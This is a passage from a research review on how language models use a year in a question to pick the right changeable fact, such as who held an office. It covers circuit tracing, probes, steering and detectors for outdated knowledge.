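Both routes fall well short of the full effect on their own. To see how they add up, Niwa and colleagues blocked every position after the year from drawing on it, then restored access for the subject alone, for the final position alone, or for both. They called the resulting increase in the correct answer's lead over a competing answer the gain. If the routes work independently, the gains should add:

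gain (subject only) + gain (final position only) = gain (both)

In Llama, Qwen and Ministral, the sum of the two routes' separate gains was within 5 percent of the gain from both together. In the DeepSeek model, the sum was 7 percent lower than the combined gain, a small but statistically significant gap. Together, the two routes accounted for 69 to 90 percent of the year's effect in the unmodified model. The rest depended on other positions, which the experiment did not separate.

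One route does not take over when the other weakens. When the researchers replaced the subject's states with ones without information about the year, the direct route's contribution did not change significantly in any model, whereas a backup mechanism would have contributed more.

Counting any gain, however small, both routes helped in 73 to 82 percent of the questions where at least one did. With a minimum gain of 0.1 to 0.3, the share falls to between 42 and 66 percent, so whether most questions use both routes depends partly on the minimum chosen.

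The balance also depends on the relation. The table gives the range across the four models for two of them.

| | Office held | Sports team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's share of the two separate gains | 64–75% | 20–46% |
| Effect of patching the subject's state | 0.59–0.77 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Recovery through the MLPs on the direct route | 0.16–0.23 | 0.43–0.68 |

Questions about sports teams, including the Ronaldo example, thus rely more on the direct route, while questions about political office rely more on the subject's state. Three interventions gave this result, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one method. The paper does not explain why the relations differ.

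The models also tended to agree on which facts relied more on each route, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Niwa and colleagues conclude that the balance between routes depends on the fact rather than the model. The evidence is a little weaker than it would be from four separately trained models, because the DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

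### Temporal heads

In an earlier study, *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini that handle dates. For each fact, they removed connections inside the model that made little difference to the answer and kept the rest as the "circuit" for that fact. They then compared the circuits for dated facts, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, with those for unchanging facts, such as the color of a fruit's inside.

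Most MLPs appeared in both kinds of circuit. A few attention heads appeared in almost all the circuits for dated facts and in none of the others, and Park and colleagues named them temporal heads. They found two in Llama 2 and one in each of the other models. Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the correct answer for dated facts and left unchanging facts almost untouched:

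| | Dated facts, before → after | Unchanging facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6% | 61.8 → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4 → 19.8% | 62.7 → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0% | 59.8 → 60.6% |

Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, but nearly all of it came from one of seven categories, national defense budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7 to 11.5 percent. The average across the other six categories fell by less than one point. Llama 2's losses were more widespread, but its average for presidents fell only from 80.7 to 75.6 percent. The heads contribute to answering dated questions, but the models keep most of their ability without them.

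Two further experiments suggest that the temporal heads respond to time and not just to digits. The heads also appeared, more weakly, in circuits for prompts such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", which refers to 2004. Park and colleagues then copied the output of a Llama 2 temporal head from questions about 2009 into a prompt that the model had been getting wrong. The model's answer for the president of Russia changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who held the office in 2009.

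Temporal heads might be part of the subject-mediated route. Their attention linked the year with the subject, and in an example about Lionel Messi in 1999, restoring the states of the subject and year recovered more of the correct answer than restoring those of other words. Niwa and colleagues describe that example as a hint of the route that they later established across four models. Their finding that year-sensitive heads hardly matter is compatible with Park and colleagues' results because it concerns a different step. Niwa and colleagues removed what heads carried from the subject to the final position, but a temporal head could act earlier, by carrying the year to the subject. Neither paper tests whether temporal heads do this.

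### Earlier evidence that models represent time and place

Researchers showed that language models contain usable information about dates and locations before anyone traced how a year selects an answer. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed Llama 2 the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, songs, films and books. They trained linear probes to predict each item's latitude and longitude or its date from the model's hidden state at the last token of the name.

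They scored the probes with *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. In the 70-billion-parameter model, *R*² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the values were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.22. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off.

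Probes alone cannot show that the model uses this information, so Gurnee and Tegmark also changed the activity of one neuron (a single unit in an MLP) that tracked release dates in the 7B model. This changed the decade the model predicted when completing a prompt that said a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reports that moving the model's internal state for a work's title along a learned curve of years also shifted the release date the model gave.

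However, these dates are properties of the subject, not conditions in the question. "Bohemian Rhapsody" has the same release date whatever year the user mentions. The probes show that a model can place a song in time, while the Ronaldo experiments show how a year in the question determines which of two stored values the model uses.

### Putting the date into the training text

Dhingra and colleagues created TempLAMA as part of an attempt to make models better at such choices. They argued that training on undated text has an "averaging" effect. If a model reads both that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, it may end up with low confidence in both. To counter this, they put the year at the start of each training example, as in "year: 2018".

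The test used T5, a Google model, and news articles from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on the articles with the year in front, and another on the same articles without the year. A third approach used nine separate models, one for each year. The scores below are for T5 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. They measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

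| | TempLAMA, 2010–2018 | TempLAMA, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No year | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front of the text | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix gives a small gain. It made no difference in the smallest T5 and added about two points across all years in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. News text helped far more. A T5 model trained on Wikipedia and the TempLAMA format scored 17.8 on the earlier years.

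Individual answers show the averaging problem more clearly. When asked who led the British government in 2011, the model trained without years answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, and the model trained with years answered David Cameron. For 2019 and 2020, the model trained with years improved only on facts that had stayed the same. None of the models predicted changes that came after their training data.

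Labeling text with dates also reduced the training needed to update the model. After 10,000 further steps on a mixture of old articles and articles from 2019, the model trained with dates matched one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The model trained without dates also improved on 2019 but lost more of its accuracy on earlier years.

The publication year is an imperfect label, because an article from 2018 can describe events of 1998. It still adds information that is usually missing, since only about 4 percent of the sentences in the news collection named a year between 2010 and 2018. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used web addresses as labels instead, putting each document's address in front of it for the first 90 percent of training, then removing the addresses so that the model would also work without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning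 (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments on artificial languages that models trained with labels did worse when the prompt was too short to reveal the information the label would have given.

### How far the two-route account extends

The position of the year may matter most in practice. In the models studied here, a token can draw only on tokens before it, so the year can affect how the model represents the subject only if the year comes first. Many people write "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?", where "Ronaldo" comes before the year, so the subject-mediated route that Niwa and colleagues describe cannot operate within the question. A chatbot might restore the original order by starting its reply with "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", but Niwa and colleagues did not test this. They kept to one order because moving the year while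 keeping the answer last produces unusual English, and a model might react to the odd wording instead of the year's position.

The experiments also cover only English, whole years from 2010 to 2020, and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Smaller models answered too few questions correctly, and larger ones would have required a lot of computation, since the interventions take about 150 times as much per example as an ordinary prediction. Nobody has shown that the much larger models behind current commercial chatbots work the same way. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent years in five languages and three date formats, but representing a year is only the first step in using it to select an answer.

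The study included only questions that the model answered correctly, so the results describe how the model selects the right value. They do not identify which route fails when a model that has learned the newer value gives an older one.

### Has anyone traced a place?

Nobody appears to have traced a place anchor in the same way, and Niwa and colleagues list locations among the conditions they did not test. The closest experiment is about culture. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) asked models, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, an equally experienced Caucasian American presenter, or either for a talk on Feng Shui. They measured how much more readily a model picked a person, rather than "either", when one of the two people had a cultural link to the topic.

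In each of eight models, two or three attention heads in the middle layers contributed to this effect. Blocking those heads from linking the related identity to the topic weakened the effect by 9 to 23 percent. Blocking any of 400 random selections of heads from the same layers weakened it less. The models also showed the association three to six times more strongly when asked about it directly than when choosing a presenter. This resembles wrong selection, because the model has the knowledge but does not act on it, although "either" may be a good answer to a question about hiring. However, the model is choosing between people named in the prompt, not recalling a value that differs by country.

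Other studies locate cultural knowledge in models but don't show how a place in the question selects from it. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds culture-specific neurons, mostly in the upper layers. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the culture neurons it examined in Gemma 3 12B encode knowledge rather than switch between cultural settings. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), changing a model's internal states made its answers more culture-specific, but naming the context in the prompt had a larger effect.

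The model may not always need a separate route for a place. In "The minimum wage in California is", California can serve as the subject, and the three stages that Geva and colleagues describe might be enough to find the rate. A proper test would put a country before a subject that has the same name everywhere, as in "In Kenya, the emergency telephone number is". Researchers could then replace Kenya with Germany and repeat each intervention that Niwa and colleagues carried out with years.

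## Outdated answers from models that hold the newer fact

A model may give an outdated answer to an undated question but give the newer answer when the question includes a date. Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this a parametric temporal conflict. They measured how often it happens in four small models and tried several ways to get the models to give the newer answer.

### Two conditions and a filter

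Each record in the study has a question *q*, an older answer, a newer answer and the date of the change. In one record, *q* asks who is the head of state of France. The older answer is Nicolas Sarkozy, the newer one is François Hollande, and the change came on 15 May 2012. A cue *c* adds an anchor from the newer holder's term, as in "As of 2014, who was the head of state of France?" The model has a conflict if both of these are true:

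*P*(older | *q*) > *P*(newer | *q*)

*P*(newer | *q*, *c*) ≫ *P*(older | *q*, *c*)

Under the definition, Sarkozy is more probable without the date, and Hollande is much more probable with it. In the actual count, the newer name only has to score higher with the date, not much higher. The definition covers both wrong selection and wrong condition.

A model that has learned neither name will still score one above the other, and a change of wording may reverse the order. Hossain and colleagues therefore keep a record for a model only if the newer name, given the cue, has an average log probability of at least −3 per token (a probability of about 5 percent per token). Below that threshold, they treat the newer fact as missing from the model.

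The filter is more lenient than it sounds, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first. If a name has three tokens and the last two each have a probability of 90 percent, the name passes even when the first has a probability of only 0.015 percent.

### How often the older name wins

The benchmark contains 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Automatic checks required the earlier holder to have served at least 180 days, the gap or overlap between the two terms to be at most 60 days, and the change to fall between 2010 and 2024. The researchers had not finished checking a sample of 200 records by hand when they published.

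All four models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions.

| | Older name scores higher (all records) | Records that pass the filter | Verified conflicts (among those that pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

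The first and last columns have different denominators. The verified conflicts range from 101 records for the smallest model to 596 for Llama, or 2 to 13 percent of the cases where the older name scored higher. In the other cases, either the date cue did not put the newer name ahead or the newer name failed the filter. The models probably lack many of those newer facts, although a different cue might have recovered some.

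The 53 percent figure is also weak evidence that models favor outdated facts. A model choosing at random between the two names would pick the older one half the time. The undated question is in the present tense, and France has had another president since Hollande, so neither name in that record is the current answer. Many other records must have the same problem, because the 8,746 changes involve only about 5,450 subjects.

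The cue sometimes changes the order in the wrong direction too. Hossain and colleagues' published rates imply that, before filtering, the cue moved 7.3 percent of all records from the older name to the newer one in Llama and 2.8 percent the other way. In the smallest Qwen model, the figures were 2.4 and 1.9 percent, so much of its apparent recovery could be a side effect of rewording the question. The filter removes about half of that model's conflicts but only 7 percent of Llama's.

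Conflicts were most common in records about heads of state, reaching 23.5 percent of those records in Llama before filtering. The models rarely had conflicts on the same facts. Of the 1,287 records that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six produced one in all four, so a list of conflicts compiled for one model would be of little use for another.

### Bringing out the newer answer

Hossain and colleagues tried several remedies on the verified conflicts. The simplest was to put a date such as "In 2014:" before the present-tense question. They also told the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact. Finally, they used activation patching, copying the model's state at one layer from the last token of the dated question into the run on the undated question.

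The last remedy was a fixed edit, which adds the same vector to the model's state **h** for every question about a given relation:

**h**′ = **h** + α**Δ**, where **Δ** = average of [**h**(*q*, *c*) − **h**(*q*)]

**Δ** is the average change that the cue produces across known conflicts, and α sets the strength of the edit. As a control, the researchers added a random vector of the same length. The table shows how often each method put the newer name ahead.

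| | Date prefix | Instruction | Patch | Fixed edit | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 42% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 79% | 15% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

The date prefix did better than the fixed edit in every model and left 93 to 98 percent of the answers to other questions unchanged. The instruction did much worse, perhaps because it does not include the current date and because base models are not trained to follow instructions.

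The fixed edit clearly beat the random vector in the two Qwen models, but only by 5 points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. These margins may be too high, because the researchers built and tuned the edit on the same records they used for this comparison. On subjects they had set aside, the edit recovered 32 to 54 percent of conflicts. The random vector's success suggests that the two names were nearly tied in many conflicts.

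All these figures are for conflicts the researchers had identified with the answer key, because their automatic detector performed close to chance.

### Why a patch and a fixed edit work at different layers

Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60 percent of the layers, because in those layers the state at the end of the question still contains little about which answer the date favors. Patching worked best at layer 23 of 28 in the Qwen models, layer 30 of 32 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama. By these upper layers, the state contains much of the answer to that particular question.

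A high score near the top layer is little evidence of where the model selects the answer, because a patch at the last layer copies the dated question's finished prediction for the first token of the name. The researchers had chosen these records because the dated question favored the newer name, so the patch was very likely to favor it too. The layer where patching starts to work is more informative, because by then the effect of the date has reached the end of the question.

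A fixed edit has to work for many questions. In the early layers, the date changes the model's state in nearly the same way for every question. The cosine similarity between the individual changes and their average was 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. At the layers where patching worked best, it was 0.36 to 0.51. The change there is probably more specific to each office and its holders, so an average fits each case less well.

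The results partly support this explanation. The fixed edit worked at least as well at layer 2 or 3 as at the best patching layer in all four models, although the difference was statistically significant only in Mistral (45 against 32 percent). However, the vector added at the early layer was calculated at the upper layer, and it can still have an effect at the upper layer because it stays in the residual stream. The researchers tested the random vector only at the upper layer, so some of the early edit's success may come from disturbing the model, regardless of the vector's direction.

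### Does a recovered answer show knowledge?

Hossain and colleagues conclude that in these conflicts the model has the newer fact but favors the older one. The recovery rate of 61 to 81 percent supports this less than it appears to, because a record counts as a conflict only if an "As of" date has already led the model to rank the newer name above the older one. The date prefix therefore tests whether a second dated wording works as well as the first. It did not in 19 to 39 percent of cases, so the model's grasp of many of these facts depends on the exact wording.

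The test also supplies both names, so a model that associates Hollande with the 2010s and Sarkozy with the 2000s might rank them correctly for 2014 without having learned who was president that year. Adding to the candidates other French politicians prominent in 2014 would help rule this out.

When the models wrote their own answers to questions from the held-out conflicts, the newer name appeared at most 21 percent of the time under any method, and 1 to 15 percent of the time with the date prefix. The models may still have held the newer fact, because base models often continue with a definition, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." The high recovery rates describe how the models ranked two names, not what a user would read.

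Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context resembling the original text. It *knows* the fact only if it can also answer four questions about it, which cover two phrasings and both directions (subject to object and object to subject). In each case, more than half of its gradable responses must be correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without first writing out their reasoning. Those facts were chosen because they do not change, so the percentages may not carry over to office-holders. By this standard, if a model ranks a newer name above the older one under one dated wording, that is at most a sign of encoding.

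A model can also learn to confirm a fact before it can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this in *The Future of Facts*, where they trained open models from four families on invented facts. When they then trained the models on a new answer, the models began to give that answer but continued to confirm the old one as well. Ranking two supplied names is closer to confirming than to producing, so a model may rank them correctly before it can name the new office-holder unprompted.

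Davidson and colleagues found traces of the same problem in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked the models whether a given song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position in a neighboring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

### Do older facts win because they appear more often?

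An older fact has usually had more time to accumulate mentions. Hossain and colleagues suggest that this extra exposure in training gives the older fact an advantage, but they test the idea only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

There is good evidence for part of the hypothesis. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training. Old facts also continue to appear in new data because, as Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, a web crawl from a given year includes older pages that are still online. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) looked for medical reviews in the public training data of the OLMo model, and suggests that frequent mentions may reinforce outdated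 findings. None of these studies varies how often an old and a new value are mentioned while keeping everything else fixed.

Newer models also have more trouble with recent changes. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), twelve models answered almost perfectly about long-settled reversals, but accuracy on recent ones was 64 percent for an 8B Llama model, 76 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. This could be because the training data mentions the new fact less often or does not contain it at all.

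The order of training matters too, so exposure cannot be the whole explanation. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on invented biographies whose details changed between 2000 and 2024. All the models were trained on the same records, some with each person's records in chronological order and others with them shuffled. The shuffled models did well across all periods, while the chronological models did well on the period they had just been trained on and poorly on earlier ones, even when the question named the year.

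The difference arises because neighboring records usually list the same employer when a person's history is in order, so a model can predict the employer without using the year. In shuffled text, records with different employers appear close together, and the model can predict the right one only by using the year.

Models may also retain information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on six similar datasets in sequence. A linear probe could then distinguish names learned early from names learned late with about 90 percent accuracy. This does not show that the model uses that information when choosing between conflicting answers.

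Hossain and colleagues' benchmark would allow a more direct test of exposure, because its earlier office-holders served for between 180 days and 17 years. If exposure matters, conflicts should be more common after long terms than short ones, controlling for fame and the date of the change.

### Moving a model to another year

If a model has learned a fact's values for several different years, developers can try to change which year it answers for by default. *Set the Clock* (2024) did this by fine-tuning (further training) on undated questions paired with the answers for a target year. It selected 5,000 questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, because the aim was to change the model's default year rather than teach it new facts.

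Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, get a similar result without training. They run a short text such as "2022" through the model and record the internal state at a chosen layer. They then multiply that state by a constant and add it to the state at the same layer when the model reads the question. In one version, they also subtract the state for the word "recent". The table compares this version with other methods on 9,000 questions about frequently changing facts, using Llama 2 and a target year of 2022. Scores again measure word overlap, from 0 to 100.

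| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated question | 9.6 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Year in the question | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.0 | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Steering | 12.3 | 12.9 | 19.1 |

The scores are low because many of the questions were too hard for these models. On heads of government in 2010, the 70B model scored 20.0 with an undated question, 55.6 with the year in the question and 63.4 with the best steering setting. Adding the year to the question was enough to get most of the gain. The best steering setting also has an advantage in this comparison because Govindan and colleagues chose it after trying many layers.

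Govindan and colleagues found that steering worked slightly better than putting the year in the question, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that a date prefix worked much better than their fixed edit. These results are compatible because Hossain and colleagues tested only records on which a date had already worked. Govindan and colleagues also found that steering with the year at a single layer worked only in the lower layers, 4 to 14 in the two smaller models and 9 to 24 in the largest, which is consistent with the success of Hossain and colleagues' early fixed edit.

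Steering can use a different year for each question, and producing the steering vector takes about 0.05 seconds, compared with 10 to 30 minutes for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to 2022 has to be trained again when its answers go out of date. *TARDIS* (2025) also uses steering without further training, but it addresses a model's general loss of performance on text from a different period.

More recent training methods are meant to improve answers about the present without erasing knowledge of the past. Zhao and Zhu further trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on a mixture of shuffled historical records and recent records in chronological order. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42 to 98 percent. Part of that rise must come from repeating the current facts in training, not from the order of the records.

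*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trains models on pairs of better and worse answers and tests whether they give the fact that was true in the period the question names. For questions about an earlier period, the score for the older fact rose from 0.782 to 0.954, while methods that edit individual facts in the weights reached at most 0.303. The standard form of this preference training lowered the overall score for old and new facts to 0.738, while the paper's modified form reached 0.982. Most of the answer pairs differed only in style, so the standard form also made the model less likely to state the facts it had just learned.

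## Detecting which stored facts have gone out of date

If a system could tell which of its model's answers had gone out of date, it could look up only those. The detector that Hossain and colleagues built performed close to chance. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report a detector that does far better. The result is surprising because the detector looks for changes that happened after the models' training text ended.

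### What could reveal a stale fact

Low confidence, where a model spreads its probability over several candidate names, is one possible sign that a stored fact is out of date. But a model can also be very confident in an outdated fact. If a company replaces its chief executive a month after the model's cutoff, the training text names the old chief executive many times and never names the new one.

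A model can also learn that some kinds of fact change often, because its training text describes many such changes. For example, football clubs replace their coaches every few years, while countries hardly ever move their capitals. However, this knowledge gives the model equal reason to doubt every stored fact about who coaches a club, including those that are still correct.

A model's weights contain no direct evidence, such as a news report, that a coach resigned after the training cutoff. The training text is identical whether the coach later resigns or stays, so the same training run produces the same weights, and any probe of the model gives the same score. That score may be a good forecast of whether the coach has left, but it cannot respond to the resignation itself.

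A model can sometimes have information about changes that happened after its training cutoff. Text from before the cutoff may announce a later change, such as a planned retirement. *LLMLagBench* (2025) also found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly from different stages of training, so a model's training data may include a little about changes after its official cutoff.

### Which facts change, and how long they last

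*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models treat changeable facts differently from permanent ones, using 35 relations and six 7-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for permanent facts with one answer, 0.41 for permanent facts with several answers (such as a country's neighbors) and 0.28 for changeable facts.

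Probes trained to separate permanent facts from changeable ones were 74 to 89 percent accurate on relations absent from their training data, against 60 to 64 percent for a classifier that used only the wording of the question templates. Such a probe can identify a team's coach as a fact that may change, unlike a person's birthplace, but it cannot detect whether the coach has changed.

The difference in confidence is less dependable. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) applied the methods of MuLan and a similar study, DynamicQA, to each other's data. It reports that models had *higher* confidence on changeable facts than on static ones, even though their answers about changeable facts were less accurate.

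Asking a model directly whether an answer will change works better. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) put this question to twelve models. On a score that combines misses and false alarms, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.875 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.807, while random guessing scored 0.637. A small classifier trained for the task reached 0.906, though it misclassified "most popular social network" as a permanent fact. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether an answer could change (0.17 to 0.35). GPT-4o's decisions to search the web had correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 with whether the answer could change, and at most 0.36 with uncertainty.

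The next step is to estimate how long a fact will last. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a model to predict this, mostly from dated Wikidata facts. They then lowered the confidence of a question-answering system accordingly:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × *P*(*d* ≥ *m*)

Here *d* is how long the fact lasts and *m* is the time since training. For simplicity, the formula ignores how long the fact had already been true when the model was trained. The predicted duration was within three years of the real one for 65 percent of facts, compared with 11 percent for a baseline that always predicted the average.

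Zhang and Choi tested the adjustment on 322 questions from SituatedQA, using systems trained on answers from 2018. By 2021, 48 percent of the answers had changed. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.13 for a closed-book system and from 0.43 to 0.24 for one with retrieval. Subtracting the same amount from every answer's confidence reduced the closed-book gap to 0.18, so part of the gain came from lower confidence overall. The closed-book system got no better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

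The estimates also helped decide when to search. A system that searched only when the estimated chance that a fact had changed was at least 50 percent was right 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for always searching. It searched for fewer than half the questions. GPT-4 was much less selective about which questions it declined, refusing 95 percent of those whose answers had changed and 79 percent of those whose answers had not.

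*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, accepts either a refusal or an approximate answer with a warning about the cutoff. A model could pass this part of the test by adding the same warning to every fact that can change, without distinguishing outdated facts from current ones.

### The chance that an office-holder has changed

Suppose someone asks in December 2026 who runs a large company, and the model's cutoff is February 2025, as it is for Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a gap of 22 months, or 1.83 years. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index* gives the average tenure of chief executives who left listed companies in 2025 as 7.1 years. If the chance of leaving is the same at every moment, then for an average tenure *T* and a gap *t*:

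*P*(changed) = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*) = 1 − *e*^(−1.83/7.1) ≈ 0.23

An answer that was correct at the cutoff therefore has about a 23 percent chance of being out of date. If the model's confidence that the name was correct at the cutoff was 90 percent, Zhang and Choi's adjustment would reduce it to about 69 percent (0.9 × 0.77).

The formula implies that 13 percent of chief executives leave each year. This is roughly consistent with Russell Reynolds' count of 59 chief executive departures in 2025 among the S&P 500's roughly 500 large American companies, or about 12 percent. But average tenure varies a lot. *When Stable CEO Turnover Masks a Deeper Risk* (Ekdahl, 2026) reports that it rose from 6.6 to 9.0 years in the first half of 2026. The table shows how much this matters.

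| Average tenure | 6 months after cutoff | 22 months | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 years | 7% | 24% | 37% |
| 7.1 years | 7% | 23% | 34% |
| 9.0 years | 5% | 18% | 28% |

The assumption that facts change at a constant rate is often wrong. A US president normally serves until a known date, which is far more informative than an average rate. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) studied groups of facts from Wikipedia and simulated medical records, and found that in nearly all of them, the longer a fact had lasted, the less likely it was to change. It calculates that assuming a constant rate can overstate the risk of change for a ten-year-old fact by orders of magnitude. Some of this pattern may come from mixing fast- and slow-changing facts, because the facts that have lasted longest are mostly slow-changing. But the risk that a company's chief executive will change probably rises as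 the executive nears retirement.

*HALO* (2025) applies a similar idea to databases of dated facts. It gives each fact a half-life and discards facts whose estimated validity has fallen too low. With a constant rate and an average tenure of 7.1 years, the half-life is 4.9 years. However, the calculation gives the same 23 percent for every company with the same inputs, so it cannot identify which companies have a new chief executive.

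### A probe for changes after the cutoff

Elbadry and colleagues tried to separate changed facts from unchanged ones. They call a fact "drifted" if its recorded value at the model's cutoff differs from the value in a copy of Wikidata from April 2026:

*a*(fact, cutoff) ≠ *a*(fact, April 2026)

The dataset has 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about owners, heads of government, head coaches and chairs of organizations. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. The six models tested are instruction-tuned, have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and come from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Their training cutoffs fall between September 2022 and June 2024.

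A model may never have learned the old value of a drifted fact, so not every drifted fact is a stale one. Among the classified wrong answers about drifted facts, the share that matched no recorded holder ranged from 52 percent for Gemma 2 9B to 86 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. Only 37 of Qwen's answers about drifted facts named an earlier holder.

The detector is a linear probe of the model's state at the first token of its answer. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could do well just by treating late years as a sign of change.

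Results are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question about a drifted fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one about an unchanged fact. Suppose two drifted facts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts score 0.6 and 0.2. The drifted fact scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

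The probe scored 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. The table compares its average score with those of other methods. The "past rate of change" method applies the formula from the tenure calculation to each post's own history of changes before the cutoff and the time from the cutoff to the year in the question.

| | All questions | Facts with an earlier recorded change | Facts without one |
|---|---|---|---|
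| Spread of token probabilities | 0.53 | – | – |
| Best existing probe for truth or uncertainty | 0.56 | – | – |
| Past rate of change | – | 0.709 | 0.500 |
| Drift probe | 0.870 | 0.905 | 0.777 |

Confidence was almost useless for finding outdated facts. Among answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff, 31 percent were given with more confidence than the typical correct answer. The past rate of change worked better than every confidence method, and using it doesn't require looking inside the model.

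### What the probe may be reading

The drift probe performs much better than the past rate of change, but it could do so even if the models contain no evidence of the later changes. The rate does not account for how long the current holder has served, when the next election is due or whether a coach was already in trouble. A model may have learned all of this, and the probe can learn from its labeled examples which of these signs preceded a change. Wikidata may also miss changes in obscure posts, in which case the probe could score well partly by recognizing well-known ones. Either explanation is consistent with the AUROC, which was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a large collection of web text and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

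The year in the question may still help a little. In the paper's appendix, a question counts as drifted if the person who held the post in that year took office after the cutoff, so a question about 2026 is more likely to count as drifted than one about 2024. But removing years and other time words from the questions lowered the AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881.

To test whether the signal is specific to each model, Elbadry and colleagues took facts that had changed between two models' cutoffs and gave both models the same questions. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 percent of comparisons. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on its own cutoff, so two good forecasts from different starting dates would produce the same pattern. A held-out fifth of the dataset would also be too small to supply the 985 questions in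 the largest comparison, so unless the researchers used cross-validation, the probes had been trained on many of these facts.

Elbadry and colleagues also report that the drift probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to those of probes for correctness and uncertainty. This is weak evidence that drift is a separate signal, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The weak correlations between the probes' scores, at most 0.20 in absolute value, are better evidence.

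### How far the probe transfers

The probe transfers fairly well to new relations. In an extended dataset with 18 relations, the average AUROC per relation fell from 0.882 to 0.821 when the researchers trained on 17 relations and tested on the one left out. Training on the original four relations and testing on the 14 new ones gave 0.785. The method also works with an uncertain cutoff. When the researchers assumed they knew the cutoff only to within a year either way, and discarded training facts with ambiguous labels, the AUROC was 0.840.

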